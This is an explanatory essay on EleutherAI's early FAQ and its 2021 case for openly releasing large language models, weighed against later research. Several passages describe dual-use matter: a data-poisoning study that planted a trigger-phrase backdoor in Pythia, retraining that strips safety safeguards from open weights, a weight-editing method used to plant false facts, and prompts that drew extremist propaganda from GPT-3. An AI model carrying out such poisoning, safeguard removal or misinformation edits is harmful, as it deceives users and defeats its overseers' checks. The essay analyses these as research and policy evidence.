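# EleutherAI's Early FAQ on Whether Releasing Large Language Models Is Dangerous

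## What the FAQ said, version by version

EleutherAI is a non-profit AI research institute that began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. Its first project was to build a copy of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had unveiled a few weeks earlier, and give it away to anyone who wanted it. Some people thought releasing it was dangerous. The group kept a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ) on its website, and in June 2021 it published a longer statement on its blog, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* The earliest known copy of the FAQ has no question about danger, and the group's full reasoning is in the blog statement.

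### Weights, APIs and what OpenAI held back

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Training uses a lot of computing time to adjust billions of numbers in the program, called parameters or weights, until the predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it on new text or study its internal workings without the developer's permission.

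EleutherAI's *Eleuther FAQ*, the most recent version of the page, gives a rule of thumb of two bytes per parameter for the size of a model's file. A model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would therefore take up about 350 gigabytes, and one with six billion would take up about 12, which fits on a good graphics card.

An open release means publishing that file for anyone to download. With API access, the model stays on its owner's servers. Customers send text and get text back, and the owner can set limits or cut a customer off.

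OpenAI moved from open release to API access within a year and a half. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It said it was concerned that people would use such models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", as quoted in the fast.ai post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). OpenAI released the full GPT-2 later that year, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021). It kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an API. VentureBeat reported that it also licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company.

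### A Discord server and four models

On July 3, 2020, Connor Leahy, who had already tried to copy GPT-2 as a personal project, posted a link to a paper on training giant models in a Discord server for machine-learning enthusiasts and suggested, "Lets give OpenAI a run for their money". Leo Gao replied "this but unironically", according to EleutherAI's early FAQ. Four days later, Leahy, Gao and Sid Black opened their own server under the name LibreAI, which they soon changed to EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. Leahy still had free access to Google's TPU chips through a research programme. In a retrospective a year later, EleutherAI (2021) admitted that the founders had not expected to get very far, but it was the height of a pandemic and they had nothing better to do.

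Later accounts of the group's motive are neater than the chat log. Stella Biderman, an early organizer, told the US Senat​e that the founders thought the non-release of GPT-3 was stifling research on its capabilities, limitations and biases. In the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *Episode 3*, Leahy rejected the host's description of the group as a band of hackers building an alternative to OpenAI's models. Leahy said the goal was always independent research, though "we were all sad that we didn't have access to GPT-3". People on a Discord server don't all share one motive, so each of these accounts is probably true of someone in the group.

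The group released its first large models, two versions of GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on March 21, 2021. GPT-J-6B followed in June 2021, with 6,053,381,344 parameters according to Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B* page. It performed about as well as Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, came out in February 2022. As far as EleutherAI (2022) knew, it was the largest general-purpose model of its type open to the public. It averaged 49% accuracy on a set of standard language tasks, against 54% for DaVinci, OpenAI's strongest model in the comparison. The group never reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, so the argument over releasing a copy of GPT-3 was about a model nearly nine times the size of any that EleutherAI released in those years.

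Two of these releases came late, and the group did not give safety as the reason for either delay. The GPT-Neo weights sat on hard drives for months because the team considered them practice runs and, according to the retrospective, "promptly forgot about them". Interest in the models surprised the team, and downloads passed 100,000 within months. The group held back the GPT-NeoX-20B download for seven days as a thank-you to the companies that had donated computing power.

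The main donor was CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company. Under a deal that Biderman announced to the server at the start of January 2021, CoreWeave would supply the chips for a model of GPT-3's scale. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, try to shrink the finished model so that it was cheaper to run, and publish the weights for anyone to use. Biderman added that the group had planned to do the last two anyway. EleutherAI therefore committed to publishing about five months before it publicly explained why publishing was a good idea. The reasons were not an afterthought, since the members describe long discussions of the trade-off in that later statement, but the FAQ on the group's website in January 2021 did not include them.

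### The documents of 2020

The oldest surviving document is probably the one for new volunteers. In it, EleutherAI introduces itself as "OpenAI: Oops All Open!" and plans a series of models with between 1 and 100 billion parameters, then a GPT-3 replica, "and possibly even bigger".

OpenAI's researchers had measured scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computing power. EleutherAI's volunteers used OpenAI's paper on these laws as a planning guide, but warned that it was only a rule of thumb. They estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed 400 gigabytes of compressed text and a trillion-parameter model needed 1.5 terabytes. Beyond that, their table lists six times as much data for each tenfold increase in parameters, up to 324 terabytes for one quadrillion parameters.

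They also estimated the computing power needed for the trillion-parameter model. GPT-3 had taken about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. Scaling that in proportion to the number of parameters, from 175 billion to a trillion, gives 20,800 petaflop/s-days, or 192 days on a large block of Google's chips running at perfect efficiency. The estimate was optimistic even in theory, because training compute also grows with the amount of data, and by their own table the bigger model needed almost four times the data.

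The document doesn't discuss safety. The volunteers did note a legal risk, since they wanted books from the pirate library Library Genesis "without inviting legal trouble". The closest they came to mentioning safety was in notes on a talk about GPT-3, where someone wrote that OpenAI was staying vague about how it split up training across machines in order to "keep everything safe". The lack of discussion is weak evidence about what the members believed, because the document is a to-do list for engineers. It is undated but probably dates from the summer or early autumn of 2020, because the volunteers were still collecting the Pile, their training dataset, the code was private, and their GPT-2-sized models were not yet working properly.

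The early FAQ survives on a subdomain of the group's website. It has thirty questions, most of them about joining, training and data. The answer about the largest model so far is dated October 27, 2020. The answer to whether the Pile is out is "Yes!", and EleutherAI did not release the Pile until around New Year, so someone edited the page after October. The site's home page has a project list that EleutherAI (2021) last updated on January 18, 2021, and the FAQ probably reached its surviving form around then.

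The FAQ mentions alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, only twice and in passing. It asks for more contributors to EleutherAI's "alignment work" and credits Leahy with having set the group's "alignment vision". The FAQ doesn't explain the term, but readers who already knew it would have gathered that the group took the long-term dangers of AI seriously. The name of the dashboard where anyone could watch the models train, Foomboard, is also an in-joke, since "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.

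The group had put its code under the permissive MIT licence but had "not determined the licensing situation" for the models. This mattered because once the weights are out, a licence is one of the few ways left for a developer to restrict what people do with them, if only on paper. EleutherAI later released both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, including commercial use.

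One unusual item in the FAQ is a plan to make the models "radioactive", with a link to a method that researchers had developed for image data. In that method, the owner of a dataset shifts training examples very slightly in a secret direction. A model trained on them picks up a slight bias in the same direction, which anyone who knows the secret can later detect with a statistical test. EleutherAI wanted to "stamp" its models in a similar way. It gave no reason in the FAQ, but the obvious one is to trace where a model or its output has ended up, especially if someone is misusing it. By January 18 the group's Radioactive Lab had begun experiments and was reworking them after comments from the method's inventors.

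The group explains only one refusal on ethical grounds in the FAQ. Asked about adding Discord chat logs to the Pile, it answered that it had considered this and decided against it because users might not expect or want their conversations in a public dataset. So the volunteers were willing to discuss harm in an FAQ answer, but they hadn't written one about the models.

The neighbouring pages don't discuss risk either. EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo* page says the primary goal is to replicate a GPT-3-sized model and release it "to the public, for free", and *About Us* describes a collection of researchers working to open-source AI research. In an interview in early 2021, before the website addressed the question, Leahy told VentureBeat that cheap, convincing machine-written text was coming whether or not EleutherAI released a model, and that the group could do most good by letting academics study the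 technology.

### The statement of June 2021 and the FAQ after it

EleutherAI was by then building a new website, having created its code repository on January 8 (EleutherAI, 2021), and served the main site and the blog from separate domains. The wording of the site's FAQ from mid-2021 to 2022 is unconfirmed. It may have included a brief question on the risks of creating large language models, but attributing a particular answer to it would require a dated copy.

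The group's description of itself did change by that summer. Thompson's page *EleutherAI*, last updated on August 6, 2021, reproduces a version that describes the volunteers as "focused on AI alignment, scaling, and open source AI research". The old *About Us* page mentioned only open source AI research. Thompson's page is second-hand and isn't a copy of the FAQ, but it fits with the blog statement from a couple of months earlier.

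The stored copy of that statement has no date either. It mentions the rival models HyperCLOVA, which the Korean company Naver announced in late May 2021, and Wudao 2.0, which a Beijing institute announced at the start of June. Clark (2021) links to the statement in *Import AI 253*, a newsletter issue of June 14. Unless someone added the mentions of those models later, EleutherAI published the statement in the first two weeks of June, close to the release of GPT-J.

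The post's authorship is also slightly unclear. InfoQ credited it to Leahy, but the text uses "we" for the group, refers to Leahy in the third person, and ends with a warning that it is not a full account of what all the members believe.

In the statement, EleutherAI acknowledges that people had raised "reasonable safety concerns" many times, but says it is "by now quite certain" that building and releasing such a model is good for society on balance. It argues that safety researchers need the weights, that OpenAI had already done nearly all the damage by publishing its paper on GPT-3, and that holding models back does not protect anyone from disinformation. The members said they would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", and gave a model with a quadrillion parameters as an example. A model of that size had appeared a year earlier, in the bottom row of the table in the 2020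 onboarding document. The row estimated how much text such a model would need. It was never a plan to build one, and it carried no warning.

A month after the statement, on July 7, 2021, the group marked its first birthday with the retrospective. It is mostly jokes and screenshots, but near the end EleutherAI wrote that safety research "was always a primary motivation" for its work, and referred readers to *Why Release a Large Language Model?* for an explanation. The 2020 documents only partly support this. Alignment work was under way by the time of the early FAQ, and Leahy was directing it. But "always" and "primary" are harder to reconcile with the founding messages or the onboarding document, where the excitement is about building something enormous. Some members were clearly worried, though. One, in a remark reprinted in the retrospective, compared AI to a Manhattan Project in which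 "atmospheric ignition is the default rather than the unlikely outcome".

By late 2025 the FAQ had shrunk to five questions, none of them about risk. They covered how to get involved, where beginners should go instead, how much memory it takes to run a model, how much it takes to train one (at least 16 bytes per parameter), and whom to contact. The text was probably written well before late 2025, because it promises a blog post on the mathematics of transformers "soon", and EleutherAI published such a post in April 2023. The group does discuss risk on its main page, where it now calls these technologies "both highly promising and potentially dangerous" and lists safeguards for openly released models among its research areas.

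| Document | Date | On the danger of release | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's onboarding document | Summer or early autumn 2020 | Nothing | Loose: inferred from the state of the project |
| EleutherAI's early FAQ | October 2020 to about January 2021 | No question on it; mentions alignment work and traceable models | One answer has a date; the last edit is inferred |
| FAQ on the new website | Mid-2021 to 2022 | Wording unconfirmed | No dated copy |
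| EleutherAI's blog statement | First half of June 2021 | The full answer | Firm at the late end (June 14); the early end rests on the models mentioned |
| EleutherAI's retrospective | July 7, 2021 | Short passage on safety; refers readers to the statement | Firm |
| EleutherAI's latest FAQ | Copy from late 2025 | Nothing | Firm for the copy; the text probably dates from early 2023 |

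## The case that alignment researchers need the weights

In its June 2021 statement, EleutherAI put safety research first among its reasons for releasing a GPT-3-like model. The argument fills one paragraph and goes roughly like this:

1. The first transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, may turn out to be a scaled-up transformer (the neural-network design behind GPT-3) with no radically new idea in it.
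2. Nobody understands well enough how such models could become dangerous, and some of the research on that question needs large pretrained models.
3. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, needs the weights themselves.
4. Some behaviour worth studying appears only in large models. The group's example was few-shot learning, where a model does better at a task after seeing a handful of examples in its prompt.
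5. Models of GPT-3's size are not catastrophically dangerous, because GPT-3 already exists and no catastrophe has followed.
6. So researchers should do this work now, before models become truly dangerous, and someone should release a model for them to do it on.

Even if all the premises are true, they don't quite justify a public download, because EleutherAI could have sent the weights only to researchers who applied for them. The group wanted to make the work "possible and easy for low-resource researchers", and an application process would have made it harder. But its main reason for not restricting access seems to be a separate argument, that nobody can keep this technology from bad actors anyway.

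The bet on transformers has held up well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google, Anthropic and OpenAI warning that their newest systems could, or nearly could, give amateurs dangerous help, for example with biological weapons. Those systems are all large language models, like GPT-3, though their makers use more training methods than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

The evidence on few-shot learning is messier. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, measured how much five examples in the prompt helped several open models. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, gained about 5.3 percentage points and GPT-NeoX-20B gained 6.0. Meta's FairSeq models gained only 0.5 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 1.8 at 13 billion. Size helped within each family, but GPT-J gained almost three times as much as the 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model. Black and colleagues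 guess that the training data explains the gap. If they are right, few-shot learning is a poor example of an ability found only in the biggest models.

### What an API leaves out

The text that comes back through an API, sometimes with the probabilities of the likeliest next words, is enough for a lot of research.

| What a researcher wants to do | Through an API | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
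| Ask questions and score the answers | Yes, at the owner's prices and under the owner's rules | Yes |
| Retrain the model on new text | Only if the owner offers it | Yes, without limits |
| Read or change internal states during a run | No, unless the owner builds a tool for it | Yes |
| Edit particular weights | No | Yes |
| Check whether an answer copies the training text | Only if the owner publishes the text | Only if the developer publishes the text |
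| Rewind training and change what happens next | No | Only with copies saved during training |

API fees and company rules can limit even simple tests. Black and colleagues left GPT-3 out of most of their few-shot comparisons because they couldn't afford the API fees. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman told senators that companies "regularly suspend accounts for researchers trying to test the limitations of their models", but gave no figures.

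Researchers sometimes need the training data as well as the weights, and part of what EleutherAI offered them was access to that data. Other researchers had found that GPT-J does better on arithmetic problems that turn up often in the Pile, its training dataset. Black and colleagues expected the same of FairSeq but couldn't check, because Meta had published the weights but not the data.

Black and colleagues also list five directions in alignment research that they hoped the 20-billion-parameter model would help with, but only interpretability clearly requires the weights. Prompts are enough to get a model to write out its reasoning, play the part of an agent with a goal, or brainstorm alignment ideas. Using what a model has learned about human values to train another system takes more than prompting, but an API with broad enough access might allow it.

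### Seven studies, and one that fits

According to Black and colleagues, the benefits of release "are not hypothetical", because earlier releases had "explicitly enabled" a number of papers on the limits and ethics of language models. Of the seven they cite, one is a blog post on interpretability from 2020, before EleutherAI had released anything, so the release that enabled it was GPT-2 or another earlier model. One audits datasets of images and text. One is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, which anyone can run with only API access. Three are about models memorising their training text, which is mainly a privacy problem.

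The seventh is the best example of what the group had in mind. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a model stores a fact in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*. They gave the model prompts such as "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" and recorded its internal states as it answered "soccer". Then they added noise to the subject's name so that the model got the answer wrong, and restored the recorded states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer.

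They traced 1,000 facts this way in GPT-2 XL, the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, and repeated the experiment on GPT-J. The states that mattered were either just before the answer, as expected, or in the middle layers at the last piece of the subject's name. At that second location, most of the effect ran through components called MLP modules.

To test this, they tried rewriting facts. They treated one weight matrix *W* in a middle layer as a lookup table that turns a key *k* (the subject) into a value *v* (what the model knows about it). Changing a fact means finding a new matrix that sends the chosen key *k*\* to a new value *v*\* and disturbs the other entries as little as possible. The solution is:

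$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Here *C* summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by *k*\* reduces the right-hand side to *v*\*, so the edit produces exactly the intended output. After they used this method to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in GPT-J, the model generated text that recommended a train from Berlin to Rome to see the tower and placed it across from the Vatican.

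Meng and colleagues made 2,000 such edits to GPT-J, one at a time. The edited model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and the edit carried over to 99.1% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more probable 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary retraining also inserted the false fact, but it left the true answer more probable on only 10.3% of the prompts about similar subjects.

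Nobody could do this through an API like GPT-3's. The researchers could have done nearly all of it without EleutherAI, though, because GPT-2 XL was already public. On that model, the corresponding figures for the new method were 100%, 96.4% and 75.4%. Tests on GPT-J showed that the method still worked on a model four times as large, which is useful but isn't a new line of research.

Whether the work counts as alignment research depends on how broadly you define the term. An alignment grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for part of it, and Black and colleagues cite it under alignment. It doesn't make a model do what people intend, but finding out what a model "knows" is a plausible first step toward that.

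### Memorised text in GPT-Neo

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, relied much more heavily on EleutherAI's work. They took passages from the Pile, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each (a token is a word or part of one), and counted a passage as memorised if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly. They tested four models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-J's 6 billion, on roughly 500,000 passages.

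Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of memorised passages by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised the share, from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450 for the largest model. These figures overstate how much of the whole Pile the models had memorised, because the researchers deliberately picked many passages that the dataset repeats. They estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the whole Pile.

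GPT-2, used as a control, completed about 6% of the same passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-2 had never trained on the Pile, so the gap had to come from memorisation rather than good guessing. An earlier attack on GPT-2, made without access to its training data, had found only 600 memorised examples.

This is technically an API study, since the researchers only sent prompts and read the output, but it was possible only because the training data had been published. Without such data, researchers can still get a rougher answer. *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models*, a 2023 survey, describes work on ChatGPT and GPT-4 that compared memorisation with how often passages appear on the web.

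Carlini and colleagues also point out that the owner of an API could make extraction much harder by limiting the length of prompts. This would hinder auditors as well as attackers. GPT-J's weights are public, so both groups can run the model without such a restriction.

Black and colleagues seem right to put this study under ethics. Its six researchers all listed Google Research as an affiliation, so they weren't the low-resource outsiders described in the 2021 statement either.

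### Whether the benefit lasted

The record up to early 2022 is thin. Better evidence comes from Pythia, a set of small and medium-sized models that EleutherAI released in December 2022 for studying how models change during training. Anyone can download 154 snapshots of a single training run.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how an attacker can slip documents into a model's training data to make it misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

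Training from scratch is expensive, so for the follow-up they resumed training Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, using text that taught it to switch from English to German on a trigger. They varied how densely and how often the poisoned examples appeared, and success again depended mainly on the number of those examples. They could do this because EleutherAI had published the code, the snapshots and the optimizer states, which are the extra numbers needed to resume training exactly. Closed models were also useful in another part of the study, where they retrained GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's API, but no API would have let them go back to an earlier point in training.

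Interpretability researchers were still using Pythia in 2026. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. A circuit is the set of connections inside a model that carries out one task, in this case copying a word from earlier in a sequence. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections from one kind also worked for the other. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the performance. Researchers who take different-looking circuits as proof of different mechanisms may therefore be mistaken. The experiment needed both the models' weights and the word counts from the Pile.

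So the benefit lasted, but it came from small, well-documented models, whereas the 2021 argument had stressed size. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI reported "zero serious requests" for the snapshots of GPT-NeoX-20B, its largest model. Researchers now use other developers' models for some of the same work. *Pando*, a 2026 test of interpretability methods, used Google's open Gemma, partly because good tools for it already existed.

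Findings from small models may not hold for frontier systems. *Who Put the I in AI?*, a 2026 study that used Pythia models among others, warns that researchers routinely find something in a small model and assume it applies to frontier systems. Black and colleagues had only hoped that results from their model "might generalize to crucial future work". The poisoning result held across a twentyfold range of sizes, which is encouraging, but the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

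### What GPT-3's existence proves

EleutherAI based its confidence that release was safe enough on one observation, that GPT-3 existed and "we have not yet been taken over by some form of malicious AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can). It concluded that models of GPT-3's scale "are not world-endingly dangerous". The inference is good as far as it goes, since people had been using GPT-3 for a year and a copy trained in much the same way would probably behave similarly. EleutherAI's own models have not caused a world-ending catastrophe since then either.

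But publishing something can be a bad idea even if it won't end the world. A year without an AI takeover is little evidence about the risk of spam, fraud or leaked personal data, and the memorisation study found a privacy problem in the models EleutherAI had released. OpenAI had also kept control of GPT-3 throughout that year.

"Models of this scale" is also a vague category. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. Developers later adopted a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which means nearly twelve times as much text for a model of the same size. GPT-3's record is decent evidence about a close copy of it, but much weaker evidence about a better-trained model of the same size.

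O'Brien and colleagues, some of them from EleutherAI, call the changes people make to a model after its release the "defining challenge" of open-model safety, since anyone can alter the weights and nobody can recall the copies. A few hundred steps of retraining remove most safeguards that developers add after training. The team had more success removing text related to biological threats before training. Their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, but could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

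*From Interpretability to Control*, a 2026 review, reports a proof that a model can pass every test of its outputs and still become badly misaligned after one harmless-looking update. So neither testing before release nor a year of people using one fixed model without apparent problems can guarantee that every later version will be safe. The proof isn't evidence that GPT-3 itself had hidden problems.

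### Careful and careless researchers

Anyone can download publicly released weights, so if access to a large model helps people who want to make AI safe, it should also help people who want to make it more powerful and don't much care about safety. The two groups sometimes overlap. Black and colleagues admit that using models to automate alignment research could also speed up capabilities research, and Meng and colleagues warn that people could use their editing method to plant misinformation.

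Black and colleagues reply that the organisations pushing hardest on capabilities already had stronger models and would gain little from GPT-NeoX-20B, while people with less money and equipment would gain a lot. They add that relatively few researchers at the big labs worked mainly on ethics or alignment, so helping outsiders should favour safety.

The point about the big labs is convincing, but the one about outsiders is weaker because it compares them with lab staff without saying how many of the outsiders cared about safety. Some just wanted to build a product, such as NovelAI, a storytelling service that built its business on EleutherAI's models. That was probably harmless, but it wasn't alignment research. To show that release favoured careful researchers, EleutherAI would have needed some idea of who was downloading the models and why, and open downloads don't provide that information.

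## The case that withholding would not prevent harm

EleutherAI's main answer to the worry about malicious users was that they would get the technology anyway. It argued this twice in its June 2021 statement, when discussing who can build a model like GPT-3 and whether keeping such a model private protects anyone from disinformation.

### "The only secret was that it was possible"

EleutherAI claimed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 the moment it published the paper. The paper showed that the method was simply to make a known design much bigger and train it on more text, which anyone with enough money could then repeat. According to the statement, OpenAI itself expected a lead of about six months at best. The group cited Megatron-LM, Turing-NLG, Switch Transformer, PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA and Wudao 2.0 as proof that well-funded organisations were catching up. It added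 that if "a bunch of random volunteers on the internet" could build such a model on donated computers, just about anyone could.

EleutherAI assumes that harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few actors cause nearly all of it, and guesses that the top 1% of dangerous actors are responsible for more than 99% of the damage. It argues that since nobody can keep the technology from them, the best course is to let everyone else study it and use it for good.

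Some of this argument was weak even in 2021. Nvidia published Megatron-LM in 2019 and Microsoft announced Turing-NLG in early 2020, so neither could have been a response to the GPT-3 paper, and both were far smaller than GPT-3. The volunteers hadn't built a model the size of GPT-3 either, and they later stopped at 20 billion parameters. Leahy had told VentureBeat in January that sufficiently large models would be "out of reach for smaller actors", which is in tension with "just about anyone".

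The heavy-tail premise supports release only if the most dangerous 1% of actors are mostly ones who can afford to train a large model, and EleutherAI didn't argue that they are. A government with a propaganda department probably can afford it, but a talented fraudster or a small terrorist group can't.

### A worked example with invented numbers

As a made-up example, suppose that models like GPT-3 would cause 100 units of harm if anyone could download one, and that release would bring 10 units of benefit, for example through safety research. If 99 of the units of harm come from actors who can train their own model, withholding the weights can prevent at most 1 unit. If only 80 do, withholding can prevent up to 20.

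| Harm from actors who can train their own model | Most that withholding can prevent | Benefit of release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 units | 1 unit | 10 units | Release |
| 80 units | 20 units | 10 units | Withhold, if it prevents most of the 20 |

If *H* is the total harm and *s* is the share of it caused by actors who can train their own model, withholding prevents at most *H*(1 − *s*). With these numbers, the break-even share is 90%. Two people who agree about everything else should therefore reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the share is 99% and the other thinks it is 80%.

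The words "at most" are needed because some people who can't get the weights will use another tool. If three quarters of the harm in the second row would happen anyway, withholding prevents 5 units and release is again the better choice. The size of the total also matters, because 1% of 10,000 units is 100 units, far more than the benefit in the example.

EleutherAI gave no source for either of its 99% figures. It's hard to see how anyone could have measured them in 2021.

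### How long OpenAI's lead lasted

The lead-time claim is easier to check. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier finished in late 2022, traces how GPT-3's capabilities spread to other developers. Cottier spent about 500 hours on it and consulted around 30 experts, but many of its numbers are rough estimates.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, so six months was a good guess. EleutherAI couldn't have known about Gopher, because DeepMind didn't publish anything about it until a year later.

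Public weights took much longer to appear. In May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 by Cottier's count, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3 that performed about as well, but researchers had to apply for the full model. BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download, followed that summer. In November 2022 Cottier was still 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3.

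OpenAI's lead therefore lasted months over a company like Google, but about two years over someone who needed to download a finished model. EleutherAI's statement does not distinguish between these cases, although someone who can't train a model gains nothing from one that DeepMind keeps on its own servers.

The study's evidence against "just about anyone" is even stronger. Rethink Priorities estimates that computing for GPT-3, including failed and preliminary runs, cost $49 million in total (90% interval $15 million to $130 million). OPT-175B cost much less, about $6 million ($4 million to $10 million), mainly because chips had improved. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this class in the first two years came from a company with more than $10 million in capital and its own machine-learning research, or from such a company working with academics or a state. EleutherAI's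 project was the only other explicit attempt to copy GPT-3 that Cottier knew of, and it didn't succeed.

The statement does better on how much the paper itself gave away. Cottier thinks that Google and DeepMind already had the staff, data and computers to build a GPT-3, and that what they lacked was the knowledge that it would be worth it. The study also estimates how far various publication decisions sped up or slowed down other developers:

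| What OpenAI or others published, or didn't | Effect | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPT-3 and scaling-laws papers | Other developers learned the idea sooner | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
| GPT-3's training settings | EleutherAI finished GPT-NeoX-20B sooner | 1 month | 0 to 3 months |
| No suitable training code | EleutherAI finished GPT-NeoX-20B later | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
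| No suitable training code | Meta finished OPT-175B later | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| No large dataset or code to prepare one | EleutherAI finished GPT-NeoX-20B later | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

These figures are loose; elsewhere in the series, Cottier guesses that the published settings saved EleutherAI two weeks rather than a month. But it is plausible that the idea helped the leading labs more than any file did. Cottier also guesses that public access to OPT-175B and BLOOM advanced performance on practical tasks by only half a month (90% interval of zero to two months).

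EleutherAI was roughly right that the paper did most of the damage if "damage" means helping rival labs catch up, though 99% is false precision. The paper contributed almost nothing to spam or fraud by people who can't train a model, because they need a working one.

Cottier also disagrees that holding back is futile. OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by about nine, partly to put off wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread significantly, but doesn't estimate by how much.

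### Troll farms and "Photoshop for text"

The rest of the case is about disinformation. EleutherAI called limiting access to language models a form of "security through obscurity", a defence that works only while attackers don't know its weakness. The group argued that people were already easy to deceive and would remain so whether or not it published a model. It suspected that the alarm was partly "security theatre", since a company loses little by putting its model behind a paid API and calling that a contribution to safety. It also argued that troll farms and social-media algorithms did more harm and got less attention. EleutherAI compared language models to a "Photoshop for text", noting that nobody dealt with faked photographs by banning Photoshop.

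The obscurity principle is sound, but it's mostly advice about designing defenses. A good lock should hold even against a burglar who knows how it works, but that doesn't justify handing out lockpicks while everyone still has bad locks. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret for a few weeks, which doesn't make the software permanently safe but gives the manufacturer time to fix it. The Photoshop comparison has a similar problem, because nobody was banning language models, and OpenAI was selling access to one.

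Leahy had made a more practical version of the argument to VentureBeat. Leahy predicted that convincing text would get cheaper with or without EleutherAI, and also argued that someone who wanted to spread extremist views would find it "much cheaper and easier", in the reporter's paraphrase, to hire a troll farm, as autocratic governments had already done.

Generating text by machine soon became much cheaper than paying people to write it. Rethink Priorities estimates that by 2022, someone running BLOOM on rented computers could generate 150 million English words in a day for about $240. The same amount from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API would have cost about $4,000. A person who writes 1,000 words an hour would need 150,000 hours, which would cost $150,000 even at a dollar an hour. These estimates support Leahy's point about falling prices more than the one about troll farms. They also suggest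 that API prices alone would not have stopped a serious propagandist.

Besides text, a troll farm needs accounts that don't get banned and people who know what their audience will believe. Producing text equal to 1% of all tweets for a year would cost about $160,000 in computing (90% interval $88,000 to $260,000), and Cottier adds $250,000 for ten software and machine-learning specialists. That is easily within a government's budget but beyond a lone extremist's, although a much smaller campaign would cost much less.

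### Extremist text from GPT-3

Two researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had warned about the kind of model EleutherAI was trying to build. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, two months after EleutherAI began. GPT-3 gave mostly neutral, factual answers to plain questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, but after they showed it three question-and-answer pairs written by a believer, it answered the same questions the way a believer would. It also produced forum threads and manifestos in the style of several extremist movements. With GPT-2, they had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to get something similar, and the resulting model could write in only one style.

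"The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models" concluded that OpenAI's safeguards were strong and that the significant risk was "unregulated copycat technology". OpenAI could close an extremist's API account, but nobody could cut off a person running a copy at home.

The study is good evidence that a GPT-3 copy could write propaganda, but McGuffie and Newhouse didn't test whether the propaganda would persuade anyone. They suggested surveys to find out, and noted that extremists' distrust of outsiders might make machine-written text less effective. They also produced all of the text with a model whose weights OpenAI had withheld.

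### GPT-4chan

A small version of their scenario happened in June 2022. According to The Gradient, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, retrained EleutherAI's GPT-J on years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where racist and antisemitic posts are common. He then used the model to run bots on the same board. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days before Kilcher revealed the stunt in a video and published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. EleutherAI had told VentureBeat that it left some datasets out of the Pile because they were "unacceptably negatively biased", but this did not stop someone from adding such text afterwards.

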